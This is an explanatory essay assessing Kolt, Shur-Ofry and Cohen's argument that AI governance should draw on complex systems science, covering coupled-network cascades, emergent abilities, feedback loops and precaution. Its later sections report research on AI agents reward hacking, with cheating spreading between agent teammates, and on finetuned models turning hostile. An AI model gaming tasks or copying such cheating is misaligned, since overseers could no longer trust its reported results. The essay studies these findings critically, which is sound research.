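# Complex systems science as a lens for AI governance: the argument of Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen

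## What the paper argues and the science it borrows

Complex systems science is the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as ant colonies, cities and financial markets, whose overall behaviour is hard to work out from the parts. It developed in physics, biology and the social sciences, and some legal scholars now use it to think about regulation. In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply it to artificial intelligence. They argue that AI systems, the process of building them and the settings in which people use them all behave as complex systems. They conclude that regulators should act early and at scale, keep their rules adaptable, and intervene on less evidence than they usually demand.

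Noam Kolt and Michal Shur-Ofry are legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Reuven Cohen is a mathematician at Bar-Ilan University. He has published on the breakdown of networks with the physicist Shlomo Havlin, who co-created the model behind much of the paper's discussion of cascades. The three posted a first version in January 2025 as *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, and the journal *Patterns* published the peer-reviewed version that August. The published version replaced "complexity theory" with "complex systems science" and "tail risks" (rare and extreme outcomes) with "catastrophic failures", and its criticism of the European Union's AI Act is longer, but the argument is the same. Kolt had already made part of that argument in his law review article "Algorithmic Black Swans" (2024), where he urged regulators to prepare for rare, society-wide harms from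 AI as well as the immediate ones.

*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* has received little attention. The Hebrew University's record of the paper shows six citations in Scopus, and no published reply seems to challenge it by name. Other publications have made similar arguments. In 2024, New America's *Complexity and Global AI Governance* drew on ideas about complexity to argue for adaptive global institutions. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, reached similar conclusions about European digital law, as did Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, about rules that sort AI systems into fixed classes of risk.

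### Complex and merely complicated

Kolt and colleagues take their definition of a complex system from the social scientist Herbert Simon, who in 1962 described it as one with "a large number of parts that interact in a non-simple way". The whole is more than the sum of its parts in the practical sense that working out how it will behave is "not a trivial matter", even for someone who knows every part and the rules by which they interact.

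A mechanical watch also has many parts, but a watchmaker who knows each gear can work out what the hands will do. Paz calls such a system complicated, meaning that people with enough information and expertise can analyse and control it. For Paz, a complex system is different in kind. Simon's definition is weaker, requiring only that it be hard to infer the behaviour of the whole from its parts. The difference matters for regulation because, if the inference is hard due to the limits of today's tools, better measurement and simulation will make it easier and weaken the case for acting on thin evidence. The weaker claim is enough for Kolt and colleagues as long as the inference stays hard during the years in which regulators have to decide.

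In a complex adaptive system, the parts also change their behaviour in response to one another and their surroundings, as drivers do when they hear of a blocked road. Companies adapt in the same way when they redesign a product to fall outside a new rule.

The paper also uses several other ideas. Emergence occurs when a system develops properties that none of its parts has and no one designed. A motorway jam, for example, can form without an accident and creep backwards while every car in it moves forwards. A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as its input and amplifies or dampens it, as when a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker produces a howl. A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's overall state when some quantity crosses a critical value, as when water cools past its freezing point and turns to ice.

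In a cascading failure, each failed part causes others that depend on it to fail. One late train holds up the crew and the platform that another train needs, and by evening the whole timetable is disrupted. A common-cause failure looks superficially similar, but the parts fail from a shared cause rather than because of one another. For example, a thousand cars with the same faulty brake part may all fail in one month. Breaking the connections between parts stops a cascade but doesn't prevent a common-cause failure.

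### How coupled networks collapse

Kolt and colleagues describe a loss of power that knocks out the internet, which in turn knocks out more power. They are citing a mathematical model from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a preprint by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) that became a *Nature* paper the following year.

Take a single network first. Its nodes have links placed at random, k per node on average. Some accident removes a random share of the nodes and leaves a share p. What still works is the one large cluster of nodes that remain connected to each other, and any node cut off from that cluster counts as failed. Call the cluster's share of the original nodes P. To belong to it, a node must have survived the accident, which has probability p, and at least one of its links must lead into the cluster. In a random network the number of such links follows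 a Poisson distribution with mean kP, so the chance of having none is exp(-kP). That gives

P = p(1 - exp(-kP)).

When P is very small, the right-hand side is close to pkP. A cluster can therefore exist only if pk exceeds 1, which makes the critical value p = 1/k. As p falls towards this value, the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing.

Now add another network of the same size, with the same k but its own random links, and give every node a partner in it. The partners might be a power station and the server that controls it, each useless without the other. The initial damage removes some stations and, with them, their servers. The loss splits the server network into pieces, and the servers left outside the main piece take their own stations down. The power network then breaks up further, and the process repeats until a cluster remains that holds together in both networks, or until none does.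 A working node now needs a connection to the cluster on both sides. The two networks have independent links, so the bracket appears twice:

P = p(1 - exp(-kP))².

This small change in the formula produces the jump. For small P the right-hand side is about pk²P², which is less than P itself once P is small enough, so a small cluster cannot sustain itself. The pair keeps a large working cluster or it keeps nothing. Buldyrev and colleagues put the critical value at p = 2.4554/k (their abstract prints 2.445, apparently a slip), and the cluster still holds 1.2564/k of the nodes at the moment it disappears. With k = 4, the two equations give these figures:

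| Share of nodes removed | Single network: share still working | Coupled pair: share still working |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38.6% | 54% | 31%, then 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

With up to a fifth of the nodes removed, the pair of interdependent networks looks only slightly worse off than the single network. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, some of whom created the model, shows simulations of two networks with 128,000 nodes each, damaged just past the critical point. The share of nodes still working levels off for many rounds of failure, then drops to zero. Anyone counting working nodes during the plateau would have thought the system had settled.

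The model shows that failure can be abrupt more convincingly than it shows that failure is unpredictable. Anyone who knows k can calculate the danger point. Chance decides the outcome only in a narrow band around that point, where the same amount of damage destroys some networks but not others, and the band narrows as networks grow. The trouble with real systems is that nobody knows how many links join the AI systems in an economy, or how many of those links are dependencies.

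The result also depends on its assumptions, including that every node has a partner and that partners are matched at random. If enough nodes can function alone, for instance because a server has an emergency generator, the collapse becomes gradual again. For random networks with four links per node, Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2013), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, found that this happens when fewer than about 43% of nodes depend on a partner. They also found that networks laid out in space, where links reach only near neighbours, collapse abruptly at any level of dependence if partners sit at unrelated positions. With a tenth of the nodes dependent, a pair of grids shrank to about 42% of its original size and then collapsed. If each node depends on the node at exactly its own position in the other network, the decline is always gradual.

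Pairing nodes of similar importance also makes the system more robust. With an average of three links per node and randomly paired partners, the system collapses once about 18% of nodes are gone. *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes* (2010) puts the figure at 35% when partners have equal numbers of links. Robustness falls as the number of networks, n, rises, according to Gao (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2011) showed in *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* that for n networks the bracketed term is raised to the power n.

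### The Italian blackout

The model's standard example is the blackout of 28 September 2003, which left some 55 million people in Italy without power, according to Swissinfo. Havlin and colleagues attribute it to the coupling between the power grid and the communication network that controls it. They simulate a cascade of failures on a map of Italy, using real locations and making every server depend on the nearest power station. One station fails and four servers lose power. Three more servers lose contact with the rest, the stations attached to the failed servers shut down, and eventually more than half of the system is out.

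Investigators for UCTE, the European grid operators' association, found a different sequence in their *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). A Swiss high-voltage line was carrying about 86% of its maximum load and sagging with the heat. At 03:01 it discharged into a tree and switched off. Its load moved to neighbouring lines, one of which could bear the overload for only about 15 minutes. The Swiss coordinators did not know about that limit. At 03:11 they telephoned Rome and asked for a 300 MW cut in imports, which took ten minutes and was too small. At 03:25 the overloaded line also sagged into a tree. About 12 seconds later, the remaining connections had switched off, leaving Italy isolated and more than 6,600 MW short. The national grid collapsed two and a half minutes after that.

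Three hours later, at 06:31, the control centre in Rome lost its data from the Florence area and the north of Rome because a telecommunications network was down. Later in the morning it also lost data from Naples and Palermo. UCTE judged that the first outage had little effect on the time needed to restore service, but that the second complicated the work in the south. The main reasons UCTE gives for the blackout are the failure to reconnect the line, the operators' lack of urgency, electrical instability, and tree-cutting practice, and they do not include a breakdown of the internet or any other communication network.

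The Italian case is good evidence that failures cascade but poor evidence for this model of how they do it, because the collapse spread through overloads inside one power system. When a line drops out, current instantly reroutes and can overload equipment far away. The outcome can also depend heavily on the state of the system that day. In May 1993 a similar series of line failures cut off most of Italy and left it 4,100 MW short, but the automatic disconnection of pumps and customers stabilised the isolated grid.

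Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, likewise observe that communication trouble reportedly made the Italian blackout longer, which is different from making it spread further. They then tested coupling in a more realistic simulation, using a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes. Current rerouted according to the laws of physics, and a control centre could reduce load wherever its signals still reached through a connected communication network. They disabled a random 5% of the nodes, a thousand times for each setting, and counted how often the grid still met at least half of the electricity demand.

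The answer depended on how failures could cross between the networks. In a worst-case version, where losing a communication node immediately shut down the power equipment attached to it, more coupling made the grid more fragile, in line with Buldyrev's model. More coupling made the grid steadily safer in a version where communications never failed, and also in an intermediate version where a communication node became more likely to fail as its neighbourhood lost power. The connection carried control signals as well as failures, and the signals stopped many cascades early. These are simulations too, with simplified physics, but they include the reason engineers connect the networks, which the abstract model leaves out.

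Kolt and colleagues write that greater interconnection between AI and other systems implies greater vulnerability, a concern that goes back to Shur-Ofry's *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy* (2024). This is too strong as a general rule. An AI system connected to a water plant might spread a fault through the plant or detect one, and we cannot tell which from the number of connections.

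### The argument, step by step

Kolt and colleagues do not lay out their case as a proof. The following is a reconstruction of it.

1. AI systems, their development and their surroundings have the hallmarks of complex systems.
2. Systems with these hallmarks resist forecasting and can fail abruptly and widely.
3. Full evidence about a danger therefore tends to arrive after the best time to act on it.
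4. Where harm multiplies with delay, while the cost of acting early only adds up, cost-benefit analysis favours precaution.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen conclude that policymakers should have the means to act early and at scale, and that their institutions should adapt as conditions change. They also call for risk thresholds (the level of risk, or of evidence of risk, at which a regulator intervenes) that suit complex systems.

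As examples of the hallmarks, Kolt and colleagues cite rapid growth in computing power and data, abilities that appear unpredictably as models get larger, and feedback loops such as house-price algorithms that move the prices they predict. They also cite flaws in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products depend. Such a flaw can show up in every product at once. They treat this as a cascading effect, but by the definitions above it is a common-cause failure unless one product's failure brings down another. The mathematics of coupled networks does not describe common-cause failures.

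Evidence of harm comes too late when the harm spreads faster than regulators can gather proof. Unpredictability alone does not cause this, because a system can be hard to forecast and still give its regulator years to watch and learn if harm spreads slowly. Kolt and colleagues use an analogy with a pandemic to argue that harm can outpace evidence. Border closures work best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it, so the case for strong measures can weaken as knowledge improves. Shur-Ofry had earlier developed this reasoning with Ofer Malcai for Covid-19. The paper adds that AI regulators face deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on or estimate the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Regulators may therefore have to settle for a good-enough decision on incomplete information, which Simon called "satisficing". In one of the paper's examples, interim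 results from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, point to a dangerous ability, and a regulator might tighten a safety standard before the final results are in.

The precautionary principle is a legal doctrine that allows intervention before anyone has conclusively established a risk, and often places the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Critics object that it forgoes the benefits of new technology and fails a cost-benefit test. Kolt and colleagues reply that where a risk is likely to spread swiftly and exponentially, delay can cost orders of magnitude more than early action, so the cost-benefit test itself favors precaution. They say that early action "often" has linear and additive costs and that the calculation supports precaution "in certain cases". Their reply therefore supports precaution against a given AI risk only if that risk is one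 of those cases.

The three demands rest on different premises, so a person can accept some and reject others. Adaptive governance, or regulation designed to be revised as new information arrives, requires little more than the premise that forecasts will often be wrong. A person who thinks AI harms will grow slowly could accept it and still reject early intervention. Lower thresholds of evidence need the most support, because they depend on the claim about multiplying harm as well as all the claims before it.

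Kolt and colleagues use "AI" for a wide range of computational systems with varying degrees of autonomy. Their examples include recommender systems, automated stock trading and the control of wastewater plants. They also include autonomous agents, which pursue complex goals with little supervision, and they expect cascades involving these agents to be broader and harder to predict. They think AI in closed or weakly connected settings probably poses less severe risks.

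Kolt and colleagues write about phase transitions and thresholds rather than tipping points, the term that summaries of this kind of work often use. A tipping point is a critical value past which a small further change shifts a system into a different state. *Law and Complexity*, an NYU Information Law Institute research page that lists the paper, uses the term in describing the field as a whole. The paper uses "threshold" for both the point at which a model acquires a new ability and the point at which a regulator should step in. These points do not necessarily coincide. The paper gives no figure for either, and it leaves setting regulatory thresholds in specific fields to future work.

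## Whether AI systems behave as complex systems

Kolt and colleagues' first premise is that AI has five hallmarks of a complex system: nonlinear growth, unpredictable new abilities, feedback loops, cascading effects and a susceptibility to catastrophic failure. They derive the last from the other four, so evidence for the premise has to come from those four.

### Growth

Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and that language datasets have recently tripled each year. They classify this as "nonlinear growth", but exponential growth does not by itself make a system complex. Savings at a fixed interest rate also grow exponentially, and their balance in thirty years is easy to calculate. The equation for this growth, dx/dt = rx, is linear, so doubling the deposit doubles the balance at every later date.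 Nonlinear systems lack this proportionality. In the coupled networks described earlier, for example, slightly more damage reduces the working share from 31% to zero.

Fast growth in inputs still matters to the argument because, if abilities appear at thresholds, it brings models to those thresholds sooner and leaves regulators less time to prepare.

### New abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its training loss, which measures how badly it predicts, falls smoothly, following a power law, as developers add computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so they can forecast a large model's loss from small ones. Abilities on particular tasks improve less regularly. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had much the same structure as earlier models but was larger, and it could pick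 up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot learning. Kolt and colleagues compare such new abilities to phase transitions.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed many of the jumps to something simpler, all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model gets each of an answer's L digits right independently with probability p, and only a fully correct answer earns a point. The expected score is then p to the power L.

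Whether a model's ability appears to jump can depend on how it is measured. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites well-known results on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If the answers are treated as three digits long, the cube root of each score estimates the chance of getting a single digit right, which is about 22%, 43% and 93%. The first increase in model size was about one doubling, while the second was nearly four. Per doubling, the chance of a correct digit rose by about 19 percentage points over the first increase and 13 over the second. On this measure, progress slowed slightly and there was no jump.

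Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with a rule that uses the probability the model gave each option, the jumps in score disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in the scores of image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

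This criticism does not account for every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey of the field, objects that Schaeffer and colleagues used too strict a statistical test for emergence. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would not pass it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and tested them on twelve datasets. Scores improved from the start on eight, but on the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until training loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when they scored the exam questions with continuous rules. Once improvement began, however, it was gradual, with no sudden leap to competence.

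Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how chance affects model performance. They trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training data, and tested them on adding longer numbers than any in training. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, success and failure. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump when a run happened to succeed. The two clusters also appeared when performance was measured on a continuous scale. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reset the final layers of a half-billion-parameter language model in 80 different ways and retrained it partly on multiple-choice questions. A version three times larger learned the task consistently.

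This result makes regulation harder, because two training runs with the same recipe and budget can produce models with different abilities. The odds that a model will have a given ability change smoothly with scale, so in principle a developer could estimate them by training many copies, but at the largest scales that costs too much.

Forecasts of model performance have improved but are still limited. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on twelve benchmarks with an average error of about two percentage points, for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as those used to fit the predictions. But they fitted only models that already scored at least five points above chance, so the method forecasts how an ability will grow once it has appeared, not when it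 will appear. If computing power grows four- to fivefold a year, a factor of 6.7 covers only about 14 to 16 months. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that further training after the main run can also change a model's scores substantially, even when the computing power used in the main run stays the same.

These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper. Much of the apparent suddenness comes from how researchers measure abilities, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that metrics do not explain every case. Forecasters are still worst at predicting when a model will first acquire an ability that no smaller model has shown, which is the question that matters most for safety.

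### What kind of emergence

Complexity scientists disagree about whether what AI researchers call emergence deserves the name. Krakauer and colleagues, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research, say that emergence requires a new, shorter description of a system that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking its molecules. An abrupt rise in a test score does not provide such a description, which can also appear gradually. They conclude that most of what AI researchers call emergence has little to do with the technical term. But in *Complex systems science in the AI era*, a forum published by Yang and Zhao (2026), the systems scientist Jiang Zhang called the abilities of large language models the best example of AI obeying the common laws of complex systems, and likened their appearance to a phase transition.

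Kim (2024), writing from a legal perspective in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, argues that a neural network shows only what philosophers call weak emergence, in which the parts and their interactions fully explain the behaviour of the whole. In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers of its own. Kim reasons that a network's output follows from numerical values and the rules for combining them, and that the same inputs under exactly the same conditions produce the same output. Kim therefore wants lawyers to stop looking for agency in the machine and focus on the people whose decisions shape it, however widely dispersed they are.

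This argument counts against the idea that AI has acquired a will of its own, but it does little to weaken Kolt and colleagues' case. Simon's definition requires only that the whole be hard to infer from the parts, and Kim accepts that a network's output has limited predictability. Weather is also weakly emergent, and forecasters still cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next month.

### FrontierMath and the length of tasks

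The paper's most striking example of an unpredicted ability is the score of OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In late 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems. Previous models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected AI to need several years to solve them. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, it scored about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better internal set-up or a different selection of problems. TechRepublic covered the discrepancy in *OpenAI's o3* in April 2025, but the version of the paper that *Patterns* published four months after that article still gives only the 25% figure.

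A rise from 2% to 10% is still large, but it is weak evidence of a phase transition. Each problem earns one point or none, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, and this kind of scoring can create apparent jumps. The comparison is also between o3 and a mix of models from several developers, so it does not track one type of model as it grows.

Scores have risen a great deal since. On Tier 4, the hardest set, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 98% in September 2026. Some of that last rise may come from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more. If correct answers to those 19 had received no credit, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version. OpenAI's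 funding of the benchmark and its access to many of the problems seem a less likely explanation. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Tao's forecast failed within two years, which supports Kolt and colleagues' claim that prediction is difficult. A high score on one test is also weak evidence of a high score on the next. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four systems solved none.

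METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found much steadier progress. It measures the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

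A trend this regular counts against any general claim that nobody can forecast what AI will be able to do. However, the rate has been harder to predict than the direction. In March 2025 METR put the doubling time at about seven months. At that pace, the length of task AI can complete would have grown from one hour to roughly seven hours by November 2026, about a quarter of the actual figure. The comparison is rough because METR has since moved to harder tasks. The measure is also an average over mostly software work, and a regulator cannot use it to determine whether the next model will be able to carry out a particular dangerous task.

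### Feedback

A prediction is performative when people's response to it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Kolt and colleagues give the example of house prices. A website estimates what a house is worth, the seller sets an asking price with the estimate in mind, and the sale is then added to the data used for the next estimate. An error in the first estimate can therefore affect both the sale price and later estimates.

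A feedback loop is dangerous only if it makes errors grow, which depends on how much of each error carries over into the next round. Suppose a website overvalues a house by $10,000. If half of any error carries over into the next estimate, the error shrinks to $5,000, then $2,500, and soon becomes negligible. If 110% carries over, the error grows to $11,000, then $12,100, and continues upwards.

The study that Kolt and colleagues cite for this example found a harmless feedback loop. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, examined the home price estimates that the property website Zillow publishes. Asking and selling prices responded to the estimates, and the estimates responded to listings and sales. But each response was smaller than the change that prompted it, and disturbances died away in simulations. The shock of March 2020, when the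 United States declared a national emergency over Covid-19, also faded from the data within months.

The paper's other main example is synthetic data, meaning text or images that AI models produce and later models train on. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models gradually lost the rare cases in the original data and then deteriorated more generally, a process known as model collapse. In a simple statistical version, you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from that, and repeat. Each fit loses on average 1% of the variance because a finite sample tends to miss the extremes, so after 100 rounds about 37% of the original variance is left.

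In that process, each generation discards the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept the real data and added each new batch of synthetic data to it. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, they calculated that this kept the error below about 1.64 times its starting level, whereas replacing the old data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. The error levels off because the nth batch makes up 1/n of the data, so its noise adds only 1/n² of the starting error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... converges to π²/6, or about 1.64. Experiments with language models, images and molecular structures showed the same contrast.

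Later work has complicated this reply. A developer with a fixed budget cannot keep training on a dataset that grows indefinitely. Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a sample of constant size, and performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed for a regression model that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving performance. This differs from the collapse Shumailov and colleagues described, in which models get worse with each generation.

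Kolt and colleagues say only that synthetic data can degrade models "in some circumstances", and they add in a footnote to their preprint that this data was central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. AI development contains feedback loops, but the evidence on house prices and synthetic data suggests that errors fade or stay bounded under fairly ordinary conditions. A regulator therefore needs to know how strong a loop is, as well as whether it exists.

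### Shared flaws and cascades

Cascading failures and common-cause failures need different remedies. The paper's main examples are below, sorted by how the failure would spread.

| Example in the paper | How the failure spreads | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A power cut disables the internet, which causes more power cuts | Each network depends on the other | Cascading |
| AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres running AI | Loss of water disables the controller | Cascading |
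| A defect in a foundation model appears in many products | The products contain the same flaw | Common-cause |
| One type of attack works on many similar models | The models have the same weakness | Common-cause |
| A popular stock-trading tool has a vulnerability | Users share the flaw, and their trades may then move prices against others | Common-cause, possibly then cascading |
| A faulty AI controller releases untreated sewage | One failure harms people and marine life | Neither |

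Of the two clear cascades, one involves no AI and the other is hypothetical. The better-supported examples are mostly shared flaws, for which the remedy is a variety of models rather than fewer connections. A shared flaw has a single source, which helps a regulator because one repair can fix every product that takes the update.

Kolt and colleagues also mention models that learn to write insecure code and then misbehave in unrelated ways. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o after further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate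 reason, such as a computer security class.

The result was a surprise, and it supports the claim that developers cannot always foresee what training will do. But it looks like a common-cause failure, in which a single change inside the model altered its answers on many subjects at once, without one bad answer causing the next. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the effect to one internal feature that corresponds to a toxic character, and found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

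### Populations of agents

Experiments with many interacting AI agents come closer to what complexity scientists usually study. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list and gained points if their choices matched. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no information about the wider group. The groups still settled on a shared name, and they favoured certain names even when agents tested individually had shown no preference, which is emergence in the ordinary sense of the term.

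The researchers then added committed agents that always chose a different name. The whole group switched to that name if the share of committed agents passed a critical level, and otherwise kept its existing convention. The researchers found this tipping point by varying the number of committed agents. It ranged from about 2% of the group to 67%, depending on the model and the convention. The game is far simpler than any commercial use of agents, but the spread of results supports the claim that the behaviour of a whole can be hard to infer from its parts.

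Vaid (November 2026) studied something closer to a safety failure in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. They kept cheating on new tasks, and rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop the cheating from spreading. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

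These figures show contagion, since one agent's conduct changes another's. They are not evidence of a tipping point, because they do not identify a share of cheaters beyond which cheating spreads through the whole network. Contagion can also have a threshold, as an epidemic does when each case causes more than one new case. If every contact with a cheater gave an honest agent a 44% chance of becoming one, a cheater with three honest neighbours would produce 1.3 new cheaters on average, and one with two would produce 0.9. The true risk per contact may be lower, because some agents may have had several cheating neighbours.

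Vaid's result is the best evidence here that misconduct can spread from one AI agent to another, as the cascade argument requires. The spread also has a partly common cause, since agents built on the same model are likely to share a tendency to copy. Cutting the links between agents would stop the spread but leave that tendency in place.

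## Acting early and the case for precaution

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city can easily limit the space it gives to cars before it lays out its suburbs, but by the time it has measured the air pollution from traffic, half its residents may need to drive to work.

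Kolt and colleagues base their third premise on Collingridge's dilemma: full evidence about a danger tends to arrive after the best time to act. The dilemma alone does not favour early action, because a regulator who acts in ignorance may choose the wrong measures. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. The case for precaution also needs the fourth premise, that the harm from delay grows multiplicatively while the burdens of early action grow only additively.

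Deep uncertainty makes it harder to decide whether to act early. A car insurer can set its prices because it knows roughly how many drivers will crash, even though it doesn't know which ones. Under deep uncertainty, a regulator has no agreed probabilities, so it cannot multiply each loss by its probability and compare the total with the cost of a rule. It can still ask how likely a danger would have to be for early action to be worthwhile, but to answer that it needs some idea of how fast the harm would grow.

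### The argument from Covid-19

Courts in many countries judge a restriction on liberty by whether it is proportionate to the harm it prevents. Under that test, the threat of a terrorist attack that could harm dozens of people justifies making airline passengers take off their shoes, but not closing the borders. Malcai and Shur-Ofry (2021), in *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*, argued that the test assumes harm is stable or grows linearly, and that the harm from a pandemic does neither.

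The United Kingdom had 13 confirmed cases of Covid-19 on 24 February 2020, 677 on 9 March and 12,647 on 23 March. Confirmed cases doubled about every two and a half days in the first fortnight and every three and a third days in the second, though the counts also depended on how many people health services tested. A court weighing a border closure against 13 cases might well have found it excessive. Four weeks later the harm would have been clear, but closing the border would have achieved almost nothing, because a few more infected travellers make little difference once a virus is widespread.

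Malcai and Shur-Ofry therefore proposed an "inverse proportionality test". Under this test, strict measures can be proportionate when the visible harm is smallest and least certain, and the same measures become harder to defend later. New Zealand's border closure and lockdown would pass, because they began before anyone there had died of Covid-19. Israel's second border closure, in September 2020, might fail, because the country already had tens of thousands of active cases.

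These examples all come from a pandemic that arrived. A fair test of the rule would also count the outbreaks that died out on their own, where a lockdown would have achieved nothing. The narrower claim that health agencies tend to wait too long has better support. Kriebel, Kim and Greenhalgh (2025), in *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, recall that agencies were slow to warn of a global emergency in early 2020 while scientists waited for "sufficient" evidence that the virus passed between people. An international panel concluded in 2021 that the alert system was biased towards inaction, and recommended acting unless evidence showed that action was unnecessary.

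Waiting for more data may not help much, according to Malcai and Shur-Ofry. Small differences in the early growth rate, or in how well people follow the rules, lead to very different epidemics. Epidemics are also fat-tailed, meaning very large ones are rare but account for much of the total harm. In a typical fat-tailed distribution, the chance of an event larger than x falls as x to the power -α. If α is between 1 and 2, the average of past events approaches the true average very slowly. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, although population size limits how large a real epidemic can be. A forecaster can then learn little about the next large epidemic from years of small ones.

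Early data can also mislead people into feeling safe. In May 2020 researchers followed more than 3,000 people who trained at a gym in Oslo, found no infections, and concluded that gyms with good hygiene and distancing did not spread the virus. The study was later presented to the Israeli parliament as evidence that opening gyms was safe. But Oslo had almost no new cases at the time, so hardly anyone could have brought the virus into a gym.

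Malcai and Shur-Ofry limit their test to risks that multiply instead of adding up, threaten a whole system, and spread over a short time. They warn that their proposals may need adapting for other complex phenomena. The reason that matters most for AI, given in a footnote, is that many such phenomena spread more slowly than a pandemic.

### From a virus to AI

Kolt and colleagues ask AI regulators to "satisfice" with measures much milder than a lockdown, such as adding guardrails to a model after interim red-teaming results. They also want measures that work across a very large number of users at once, so they accept that automated checks may have to replace some human oversight, despite their shortcomings.

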